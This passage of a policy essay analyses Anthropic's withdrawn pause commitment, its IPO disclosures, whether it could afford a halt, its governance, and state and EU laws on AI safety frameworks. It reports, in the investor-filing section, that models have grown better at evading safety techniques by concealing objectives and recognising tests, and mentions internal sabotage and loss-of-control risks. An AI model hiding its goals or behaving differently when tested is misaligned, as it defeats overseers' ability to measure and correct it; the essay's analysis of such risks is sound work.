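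The contrast between levels 3 and 4 is the strongest part of Karnofsky's testimony. The company, the policy and the type of evidence were much the same at both levels, but an unwelcome finding had much more serious consequences at level 4, which is where he describes the pressure. He credits the policy with achievements at level 3. Researchers worked on classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content, largely because the policy required them, and many teams with other priorities helped make them work. At level 4, he saw a choice between long shots that would probably waste effort and gradual improvements made in the hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

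Karnofsky wanted the policy changed, which gave him a reason to stress its faults. But pressure on his own company's safety assessments is awkward for an employee to admit, which makes his account more believable. He doesn't identify any particular decision that went wrong. His account shows that when crossing a threshold would have serious consequences for a company, the people who judge whether it has been crossed can come under pressure. It doesn't show that Anthropic ever failed to recognize that a threshold had been crossed.

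The company can relieve that pressure by reducing the consequences of the finding or by letting somebody else make it. Anthropic mostly chose the first. Karnofsky expects staff to find it easier to be honest in the new Risk Reports, because a bad conclusion no longer forces the company to stop. But a bad conclusion also has less effect. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

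Version 3.0 required outside review only when a report covered a highly capable model and left out information that an outside researcher would need. Karnofsky would have liked a somewhat lower bar and hoped to start regular reviews sooner, but he is wary of promising them. An unreasonable reviewer could do great damage, and Anthropic would struggle to respond publicly without revealing secrets. Impartial reviewers are also scarce, because many Anthropic employees have friends at the nonprofits that could do the work and may become major donors to those nonprofits. These difficulties are real, but the trial in Gujarat made pollution audits far more accurate by changing who chose and paid the auditors, without weakening the pollution limits.

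The new policy hasn't removed the incentive entirely, because a finding that a model is highly capable can still lead to outside review and, if Anthropic is far ahead, to a delay. The old escape clause would have created a similar problem. GovAI points out that a company relying on it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little to the risk, whether or not they did.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

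Mowshowitz argues that it did, and that people had relied on the promise. He thinks Anthropic was right to admit this openly before the policy forced a decision, but should still be trusted less. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, takes a similar view. He thinks the old policy was so obviously unworkable that Anthropic should never have published it. He wants the company to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but thinks that stopping *because of* the old policy would have looked like self-sabotage.

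Habryka's main evidence is his own memory of private conversations, which outsiders can't check. He recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. He says some told him they were aiming for security against state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they couldn't achieve it.

The public record also supports this, though less strongly. In a 2023 exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the pause commitment and called such criticism lazy. According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger also thought there was a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause. Habryka opened a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 its estimated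 probability had fallen to about zero.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, has conceded much of the criticism. He wrote that staff in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound far more "ironclad" than was justified, and that this showed poor judgement, including his own. He accepted that the policy had played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety. But he denied that there had ever been a secret understanding of what the commitments meant, and thought instead that the early versions had left a great deal unclear.

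Hubinger defends his 2023 comments as a claim about the policy's text. He was answering someone who thought the policy didn't set out its lines, and he showed that it did, but he didn't claim that Anthropic would never move them. He now thinks people should expect less from such policies, because the plan depended on governments turning them into regulation. Thomas agrees that critics have taken the exchange out of context. Habryka replies that the text left out the most important condition, which was whether Anthropic's leaders still thought a pause was a good idea.

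Karnofsky says in his defence that he never saw a voluntary pause as the purpose of these policies. When METR introduced the idea in 2023, it suggested an escape clause. A developer could continue scaling if it believed that rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of stopping them, including intensive campaigning for regulation. It would then have to tell its staff, board and government that its scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky's later report on if-then commitments included the simpler escape clause, which applies when rivals are close to building a more capable model.

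These texts support Karnofsky's account of his own record, and both Habryka and Thomas accept that he was consistent. They give Anthropic less support. The company could have written from the start that it would pause only if its rivals accepted similar rules, but it told the British government that it was acting unilaterally. Karnofsky admits that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise, and he holds the company responsible for that. He would still like more specific examples of who promised what and who made important decisions because of it.

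He also rejects the idea that the company could rewrite the policy whenever it liked, since this revision took a year of hard work. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the promise meant nothing, because a rule that takes a year to remove can influence many decisions in the meantime. But it doesn't really answer Habryka, because Anthropic still removed the rule before it ever had to pause.

### Self-interest or collective action?

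Several details fit the collective-action explanation well. Anthropic kept the safeguards it could maintain alone, and it still promises to delay when it is far ahead or when its rivals are careful. In those cases, stopping wouldn't give the lead to a reckless developer. Anthropic had also never properly defined the level 4 safeguards, so instead of dropping the pause commitment, it could have defined them in a way that was easy to meet. It considered this but decided it would undermine the spirit of the policy. A company that cared only about appearances would probably have chosen the easy definition over headlines about abandoning a safety pledge.

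Other details fit self-interest better. The old escape clause already covered the case where a careless rival had crossed a threshold or was about to. The 2026 change freed Anthropic to cross first, with its rivals some way behind. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it still has a significant lead. And it left out commitments that would hardly have slowed it down, such as GovAI's suggestions of minimum staffing for the safety goals or board approval before the release of models above a certain capability. The fear of losing a race explains why a company won't promise to halt, but it doesn't explain these omissions.

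The timing fits both self-interest and sincerity. The promise helped Anthropic recruit while a pause was a distant prospect, and the company withdrew it as a pause came closer, as a self-interested company would. But a sincere company might also have made the promise in 2023, when regulation seemed likely, and changed its mind when regulation didn't come. Critics also point to the money that staff stand to make from a stock offering, though this doesn't show what motivated anyone.

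The two motives are especially hard to separate in Karnofsky's case because he thinks safety policy should take account of business costs. He wants as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain", because in his view burdensome rules with modest benefits provoke a backlash against safety. He also thinks a company has to stay competitive to do any good, so the policy that protects its revenue is often the one he would choose for safety. The remaining promises to delay could eventually separate the motives, because if Anthropic had a clear lead and no strong argument that its AI was safe, stopping would cost it money without helping a careless rival.

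The commitment Anthropic withdrew was triggered by a gap between what its models could do and the safeguards it had, so it wasn't a pessimism condition. The closest thing to one in the old policy was a duty attached to a lower threshold, for models that could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. At that threshold, Anthropic was mainly concerned about sabotage by AI systems inside the company. According to GovAI, Anthropic had promised that on reaching it, the company would make a positive case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped both the threshold and the duty, and kept the argument about sabotage risk only as a recommendation.

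Karnofsky's main reason for not promising more about misalignment is uncertainty. He thinks some of the main risks may not appear until systems are very advanced, and that much of the research is too exploratory for anyone to predict whether it will succeed. He sees a real chance that developers will come to understand the risks very well, but also a real chance that they will have only an educated guess. This uncertainty is a good reason not to promise a halt years in advance, but Anthropic could still publish what evidence would make its guess pessimistic.

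## What investors are told and what a halt would cost

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Before selling them, the company had to publish a registration statement describing its business and risks, which it did on 26 October. Investors can sue over false statements in it, so Anthropic had good reason to word it carefully. The filing and its November amendment also contain enough figures to estimate roughly whether the company could afford to stop.

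### Many warnings and no stopping rule

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing to risk factors, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or give it a high degree of autonomy. It also warned that progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

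Some of the warnings are about alignment itself. Anthropic's models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives. The company told investors that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In an earlier draft of the filing, it made a similar point about models that know they are being tested (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*).

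This fits the honest-uncertainty explanation, since Anthropic told investors much the same thing it told researchers in its August Risk Report. But it also weakens the case for waiting, because if measurement may get worse, a company that puts off writing a condition until it can measure alignment better may wait forever. A decline in that ability could itself be a condition, for instance if auditors found fewer of the goals planted in each new generation of models. In the passages Nolan quotes, Anthropic describes such a decline as a risk but attaches no consequence to it.

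Anthropic told investors that safety work "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accept fewer limits, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. More than 80 per cent of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. In the draft that Wang and Soni saw, Anthropic attributed its revenue to new models and said that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was inherent to staying at the frontier. It also said that safety work requires a lot of resources and has unclear returns.

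Anthropic also warned that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at shareholders' expense, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* So investors know that Anthropic might give up money for safety, but not when. The closest thing to a stopping rule is the release process that Sharma (2026) describes in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. A team studies each new model for abilities that would help cyberattackers, and the company then decides case by case whether to release, restrict, delay or withhold it. No reported passage of the filing names evidence that would lead Anthropic to stop because alignment was too hard.

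Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. He says the core of its business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He also thinks the company understated both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal business.

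According to *Safer AI through more powerful models?* in The Business Times, Anthropic argued that making AI safer requires making it more powerful. An investor who believes this would expect a halt to hurt both profits and safety, and would have little reason to ask for a stopping rule.

### Can Anthropic afford to stop?

Anthropic had committed to $895.4bn of purchases and leases by its amended filing on 2 November, nearly all for computing capacity, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $16.96bn. Deals without fixed amounts could require another $150bn to $175bn, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

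However, the commitments run as far as 2045, and only $69.8bn falls due within twelve months. That is still slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate ($67.8bn).

Anthropic would have to pay most of these bills whether or not it halted. Reuters found that about 80 per cent of an earlier total of $518bn was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The cost of halting is therefore mainly the revenue that Anthropic would lose, not the commitments themselves, though they determine how long it could survive the loss.

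If Anthropic stopped selling its models, it would lose all its revenue at once. If it only stopped training new ones, the loss would be slower and harder to predict. The 80 per cent figure suggests that up to $13.6bn of revenue in a quarter like the last one depends on recent models. Customers move to the newest model because it is available, and many would probably keep using it until somebody offered a better one, so this revenue wouldn't necessarily disappear after six months without a release.

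They might not have to wait long, since Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that models anyone can download trail the leading ones by about four months. Two customers without long contracts supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

Against this, Anthropic had $131.8bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised more in November. It sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares in the public offering, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026), and existing shareholders sold the rest. At $83 each, the company's shares raised about $79bn before fees, and a private sale to large technology companies added $26bn. The total was roughly $237bn, or 3.4 times the payments due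 in the first year.

Third-quarter figures from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) imply that Anthropic also has about $23bn a year in salaries and other running costs, excluding computing and a $2bn non-cash charge. The table shows what would happen in the first year if Anthropic kept different shares of its revenue.

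| Share of revenue kept | Revenue for the year | Cash used | Cash left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | $68bn | $25bn | $212bn |
| Half | $34bn | $59bn | $178bn |
| One fifth | $14bn | $79bn | $158bn |
| None | $0 | $93bn | $144bn |

These estimates are crude. Some of the running costs are partner fees that would fall with revenue, and some are pay in shares, which uses no cash. But Anthropic may need to keep some of its cash for other purposes. Even so, the company could apparently earn nothing for a year and still have more cash than it had in September.

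The second year would be much harder to afford. Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an estimated $103bn a year on average once suppliers have delivered the capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If Anthropic paid that much and still earned nothing, it would end the second year with about $18bn. If it kept half its revenue, its money would last almost three years. A temporary halt therefore looks affordable, but an indefinite one would require new money or easier terms from suppliers.

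Sharma suggests that boards work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. If Anthropic's payments were spread evenly over the year, about $17bn would fall due in 90 days, equal to 7 per cent of its cash.

A pause in training could bring in some money at first. In the first half of 2026, at least 66 per cent of Anthropic's spending on computing went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27 per cent went to serving paying customers. Customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply, so it could use some of the chips freed by a pause to serve them. It could also stop buying the extra capacity it gets at short notice, on which it spent $5bn in the third quarter.

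Shareholders could lose far more than the company's cash. Anthropic was worth about $1.75tn at the end of its first day of trading, counting all the shares that could still be issued, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). A 10 per cent fall would cost shareholders $175bn, two and a half times the payments due in the first year. In September, owners hoped for a valuation of over $2tn, based on a forecast of $190bn to $200bn in revenue for 2028, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* (2026). The forecast is almost three times the recent rate of revenue, so even a halt that left Anthropic solvent could make its shares look badly overpriced.

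Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. It could make a halt cheaper by negotiating the right to cancel or resell some of that capacity if a published pessimism condition were met. Suppliers would presumably charge for this, but paying the extra would give outsiders a reason to believe the company meant its promise.

### Who could order a halt

Shareholders might normally replace the board of a listed company that stopped selling its best product, but Anthropic has largely removed that risk. Its seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Each co-founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Another special share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect four of the seven directors, although one of those seats needs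 further approval. The trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This gives them legal room to adopt a precise stopping rule even if it would probably lower profits. Anthropic therefore can't easily blame public shareholders if it doesn't adopt one.

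Even so, the trust might not order a halt. It can't directly dismiss the chief executive, though it elects most of the board, which has a committee on safety and risk. Mowshowitz writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks its members look better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) writes that before the offering, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant and the chief executive could break ties.

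Outside shareholders can't easily make the trust do its job either. According to Sharma, they can enforce the trust agreement only if they hold at least 10 per cent of the relevant votes for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. At the first day's closing price, such a stake would cost about $100bn.

The people with the most control also own a lot of stock. Each founder has between 241 and 245 million ordinary shares, worth about $23bn to $24bn at the close. A 10 per cent fall would cost each of them more than $2bn. It is hard to know how much that would matter to someone who would still have $21bn. Some of the company's staff have also pledged shares to charity.

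Ordinary employees may feel the pressure more, because company stock probably makes up most of their wealth. Anthropic has granted options on 1.77 billion shares, and most existing holders must wait up to 180 days before they can sell all their shares. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day. A halt announced during that period would cut the value of the shares they couldn't yet sell. This could affect how they interpret a failed alignment test, even if nobody orders them to keep quiet about it.

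Suppliers have mixed interests. Amazon and Google sell computing capacity to Anthropic, resell its models, and each own a non-voting stake worth more than $100bn at the offer price. If Anthropic stopped training, long contracts would protect much of their income as suppliers, but they would lose money as shareholders and resellers. Google, which develops its own models, might win some of Anthropic's customers.

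Anthropic's financing terms create more direct pressure against a halt. Google can tie $30bn of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. If Google did so and a halt made Anthropic miss a target, Anthropic could lose funding just when it needed the money.

The chipmaker Broadcom is financing $42bn of Anthropic's chip rent at 9 per cent interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and interest compounded yearly, it would owe almost $65bn after five years. Deferring the interest eases the strain of a short halt but makes a long one harder to recover from. Creditors have influence even without votes, because Anthropic may have to ask them for more money.

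### Why warnings are cheaper than promises

American securities law helps explain why Anthropic could warn investors about the end of humanity more easily than it could tell them when it would stop. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement contains an important falsehood or leaves out something investors needed to know, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A company that warned of a danger can cite the warning in its defence if the danger comes true, so lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies stock offerings and was quoted by CBS News, noted that long lists are common.

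A company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. Anthropic mentioned its recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). But a developer that would stop at the first bad sign could publish the same warning about catastrophe as one that would never stop, so investors learn almost nothing from it about when either would stop.

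A company also takes little legal risk when it praises itself vaguely. American courts call such praise puffery and usually dismiss claims based on it, on the grounds that no reasonable investor would rely on it. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected a suit based on a health insurer's general statements about integrity and following the rules. In the *Massey Energy* litigation (2012), a court let investors proceed with a suit against a coal company that had advertised its safety record, including its injury rate, before an explosion killed 29 miners.

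Anthropic told investors that building safe AI is "a collective responsibility" and that "the market will reward it", which is much more like the insurer's language. If Anthropic instead published its audit results and promised to stop when its auditors missed more than five of twenty planted goals, investors would have figures to check and something definite to sue over.

A 1995 law created a legal safe harbour for companies' forecasts and plans that come with meaningful warnings, but it excludes initial public offerings. Anthropic therefore couldn't rely on it in its registration statement, though courts sometimes protect carefully qualified predictions under an older, similar doctrine. A specific promise would have been riskier in this document than almost anywhere else, so its absence is only weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders were willing to do.

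The excuse won't last, because Anthropic is now a listed company and the safe harbour can cover the plans it publishes. A promise isn't false just because the company later changes its mind. Investors would generally have to show that its leaders never meant to keep it, or that they hid something they already knew, such as a failed audit. A sincere company therefore has less to fear, but even a weak lawsuit costs money, and a sharp fall in the share price after a broken promise would make a lawsuit more likely.

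Research on company forecasts suggests that fear of lawsuits makes executives less precise. *The Effect of Legal Environment on Voluntary Disclosure* (Baginski, Hassell and Kimbrough, 2002) compared earnings forecasts in the United States with those in Canada, where lawsuits were less of a threat. Canadian managers made forecasts more often, more precisely and further ahead. The two countries differ in other ways, so the law may not explain the whole gap.

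In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (2009), Rogers and Van Buskirk followed companies involved in 827 class actions over their disclosures and found that the companies gave investors less information afterwards, even though the 1995 safe harbour was already in force. Both studies are about financial disclosure, which is much easier to check than alignment. They make it plausible that lawyers would weaken a draft pessimism condition, but they don't show that this happened at Anthropic.

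### Why the rise in the share price proves little

Investors ordered about six times as many shares as Anthropic and its existing holders were selling. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17 per cent above the offer price. This demand is not enough to show that investors accept a company being candid about danger, or that Anthropic could have published a stopping rule at no cost.

The warnings were hardly new by then, because Reuters had reported on the draft in September. They also gave investors little reason to prefer other shares. Mowshowitz remarks that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's stock and its bonds would perform identically. An investor who cares only about returns can ignore extinction, since no portfolio would help, but can't ignore a halt that affects Anthropic and not its rivals.

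Suppose, with invented numbers, that a published condition added a 5 per cent chance of a halt that would cut Anthropic's value by 30 per cent. The company's value should then fall by about 1.5 per cent, or $26bn. On the first day, the shares fell by 13 per cent between the opening and the close, so nobody could have picked out such a small effect. To test the market's reaction, Anthropic would have to publish a condition on an ordinary day, and researchers would compare its share price with those of similar companies. Even then, investors might sell because the condition made them think alignment was going badly, not because they feared a halt.

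OpenAI hasn't faced this test either. It filed confidentially for an offering in June 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, called going public this year "ill-advised", and the company plans to wait until 2027, according to Yeni Şafak. When it held back a new model in September after poor safety results, it had private investors but no public share price. It hasn't published a pessimism condition. Anthropic was private in 2023, when it promised to "sound the alarm" without saying what evidence would make it do so. Listing may give a company more reasons to be vague, but both companies were vague before they had any public shareholders.

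## How laws and governments reward or punish specific promises

Since January 2026, a developer that breaks its own safety framework may also be breaking California law. New York will enforce a similar rule from January 2027 and Illinois from January 2028. In all three states, the company writes the promises that the state enforces, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

### Three state laws and a European code

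California's SB 53 places its main duties on companies that train very large models and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, mitigations, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around human oversight.

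New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 copy most of this. New York's governor signed the act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text in New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires the company to describe each subject "in detail". The Illinois law passed with almost no opposition, by 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

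The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for frameworks and audits | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
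| What the company publishes | Its framework | Its framework, "in detail" | Its framework | A summary, if needed to manage the risk; the regulator gets the full text |
| Must it follow the framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed |
| Changes | New version and reasons public within 30 days | Same | Same | New version and reasons to the regulator within five business days |
| False statements | Banned if material, unless made reasonably and in good faith | Same | Same | The AI Act allows fines for misleading the regulator |
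| Largest penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later one | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| Outside audit | None required | None required | Yearly | Outside evaluators test models, with exceptions |

### What an exact promise adds to a company's liability

None of the state laws sets a minimum standard for what a framework must promise. Suppose a company adopted the vague condition invented earlier, promising to "reassess our approach and take appropriate action" if its auditing methods proved inadequate. Its auditors then miss seven of twenty planted goals in each of two successive generations of models, and it trains a larger model anyway. To win a case, California's attorney general would have to show that the methods were inadequate in the company's own sense of the word, or that nobody reassessed anything. The minutes of one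 meeting at which staff discussed the problem might be a sufficient defence. Under the crisp version, which forbids training a larger model after more than five misses twice in a row, the attorney general would need only the audit results and the date training began.

A company that states an exact condition takes on more liability, in New York and Illinois as well. How much more depends on how strict the condition is. xAI's numerical limit on lying is exact, but so lenient that it adds little legal risk. The laws therefore discourage conditions that are both exact and likely to constrain the company.

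The good-faith exception doesn't remove this risk, because it covers statements but not conduct. It protects a company that honestly and reasonably reports that its auditors found seventeen of twenty goals, even if the figure later turns out to be wrong. A company that promised to stop and then didn't has no such protection, even if it meant well.

The fines are tiny for a company as large as Anthropic, which takes in $1m about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate of revenue. The laws don't specify whether a breach that lasts for months counts once or once a day. New York and Illinois do set a daily penalty of $1,000 for failing to file a registration form, so their legislators could have set one for these breaches too. Even if a court counted every day, a year-long breach in California would cost at most $365m, or two days of revenue. No company would halt for a year to avoid that.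 Fines of that size also shouldn't deter a company from making an exact promise, since enforcement discourages precision only when breaking a promise is expensive.

Private lawsuits could be a bigger threat. The AI laws in New York and Illinois expressly bar private suits to enforce them, but California's has no such clause, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out. California also has a general unfair competition law, which lets people who have lost money or property ask a court to stop a business from breaking other laws. Someone might use it to seek an order holding a developer to its promise to halt. This use is untested, but such an order could cost the developer billions of dollars, which gives a cautious lawyer some reason to strike an exact halting condition from a draft.

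### How a company can avoid being bound

A company that sees its audits going badly can change its framework. None of the three states requires it to get permission or give notice first. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and a justification that hid the bad audits might count as a misleading statement. So a developer can't drop a condition silently, the way many companies dropped their emissions targets.

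A company can also put the specific promise in another document. OpenAI already has one framework for its legal duties and another for its main safety rules. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California and called its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. A court might still treat the voluntary document as part of the framework. The ban on misleading statements covers both documents because it applies to anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

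Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The timing fits the prediction that companies will loosen their wording as penalties rise, but it is weak evidence. Karnofsky had begun pushing for the rewrite seven months before the governor signed the bill, and he was worried about having to pause rather than about a legal penalty.

Legislators loosened their own wording too. Earlier drafts of SB 53, collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), required companies to describe their testing "in specific detail" and to hire independent auditors from 2030. Legislators removed both requirements. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists other changes, including the new good-faith exception and a lower maximum penalty, down from $10m. New York cut its penalties from $10m and $30m to $1m and $3m, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.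 The drafting history doesn't show who asked for each change. If developers did, their interests shaped how specific the law requires them to be.

### What auditors will check in Illinois

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, reports whether the company has substantially complied, and explains any material deviation. The company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

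These are sensible safeguards, but the company will still choose and pay its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the trial. The Illinois law doesn't provide for random assignment, a central fund or repeat measurements.

The audit also covers only whether the company did what it said it would. The law firm Akerman compares the act to securities law because it requires disclosure and leaves the public to judge whether a model is acceptable. An auditor can check a number in a framework but has little to check in a promise to respond appropriately, so a vague company should find the audit easier to pass.

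Audits can also reward exact promises. A company that means to keep such a promise currently has trouble proving it, and a clean report from a competent auditor would help because an insincere rival couldn't easily get one. Whether that benefit outweighs the extra exposure will depend on how much customers, recruits and investors care about the reports, and nobody will see one before 2028.

Others are considering audits. According to DLA Piper (2026), a bipartisan pair of federal legislators has circulated a draft that would have the government license auditors, and Virginia has ordered a study of the idea. A New York State Senate bill would add outside checks on whether a developer follows its own framework. Audits would check compliance more reliably, but a company could still make compliance easy by promising very little.

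### The European code makes vagueness harder

Europe comes closer to requiring a stopping condition. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must define measurable tiers of risk, normally based on what a model can do. It may add measures of a model's inclinations, such as a tendency to deceive. One of the four dangers it must always consider is loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The company promises to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

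A vague framework could fall short of the code, so vagueness offers less legal protection than it does in California. But the company still chooses its own criteria for what is acceptable. An exact but lenient criterion would satisfy the demand for measurability with less risk of the company breaking its word than a strict one, so the code mainly discourages strictness rather than precision. The possible fines are also much larger than in the American states. A fine of 3 per cent of a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate would be about $2bn, two thousand times California's maximum for one violation. To impose it, the Commission would have to find a breach of the AI Act itself, because the code isn't law.

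The code also gives the regulator the full framework, while the public may get only a summary. The American laws do something similar on a smaller scale. They require large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months, and they exempt these summaries from public-records laws. If developers are vague because they have several audiences, these confidential documents should be franker than the published ones. Only the officials who read both could check this.

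### Deception, and the use of warnings as evidence

Older laws apply to safety promises as well. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC has long applied this to broken privacy promises. It usually obtains an order for a first offence, and large fines follow if the company breaks that order. In 2019, for example, Facebook agreed to pay $5bn over charges that it had violated a 2012 privacy order.

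A developer could be in similar trouble if it published a stopping rule it never meant to follow and customers chose its products partly because of that rule. The deception would be easier to prove if the rule were exact. But a vague reassurance also carries some risk, because the FTC considers the overall impression a claim gives. A company faces the least risk if it says nothing about when it would stop, as developers have mostly done.

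An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the FTC had opened an inquiry covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, and Axios reported that it had been under way for weeks. The official did not confirm a violation. It is not yet clear whether the FTC will treat safety frameworks as claims made to consumers.

States have gone further, though so far only with allegations. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT was. In September the state asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, a request still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over harm to users. They want a court to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it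 can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. If a judge agreed, alignment would become a legal condition of development, though the states give no test for "ensure", just as Anthropic's 2023 essay gave none for "sufficient evidence".

On 12 November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court, alleging that the companies knowingly built systems they can't reliably control. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* quotes the groups' claim that there is "no reliable method" of controlling them. National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants, seek halt to development* explains that the groups are suing under California's unfair competition law and say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harm. They want the court to bar the companies from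 developing or deploying new models. When these reports appeared, the companies hadn't answered the claims in court and no judge had ruled on them.

Much of the groups' evidence is what executives have said, including Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance of disastrous outcomes and a remark Altman made in 2015 about AI ending the world. Neither remark is precise, so a company would have to stop giving warnings, not just keep them vague, to protect itself from this kind of lawsuit.

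A specific published condition could help either side in such a lawsuit. If the developer could show that the condition hadn't been met, it would have some evidence of taking care, but if the condition had been met and the developer had carried on, that would be the plaintiffs' best evidence. The risk of a lawsuit therefore gives a company that would really stop a modest reason to publish a condition, but it gives a company that wouldn't stop a strong reason not to publish one.

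### Political reactions

Legislators may also copy what a company publishes. SB 53, for example, made published frameworks compulsory. According to its opening findings, the major developers had "already voluntarily established" them as best practice. A company that wants its rivals to adopt a pessimism condition might welcome this, but one that isn't sure its condition is good might worry about being stuck with it, or about a legislature adopting the threshold without the careful exceptions.

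A government can also punish a company for its position. Anthropic warned investors in its registration statement about "disproportionate regulatory action", and it had already clashed with the Pentagon. In February, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, ruling out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech, but in September a divided appeals court upheld the label, as Nolan reports. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

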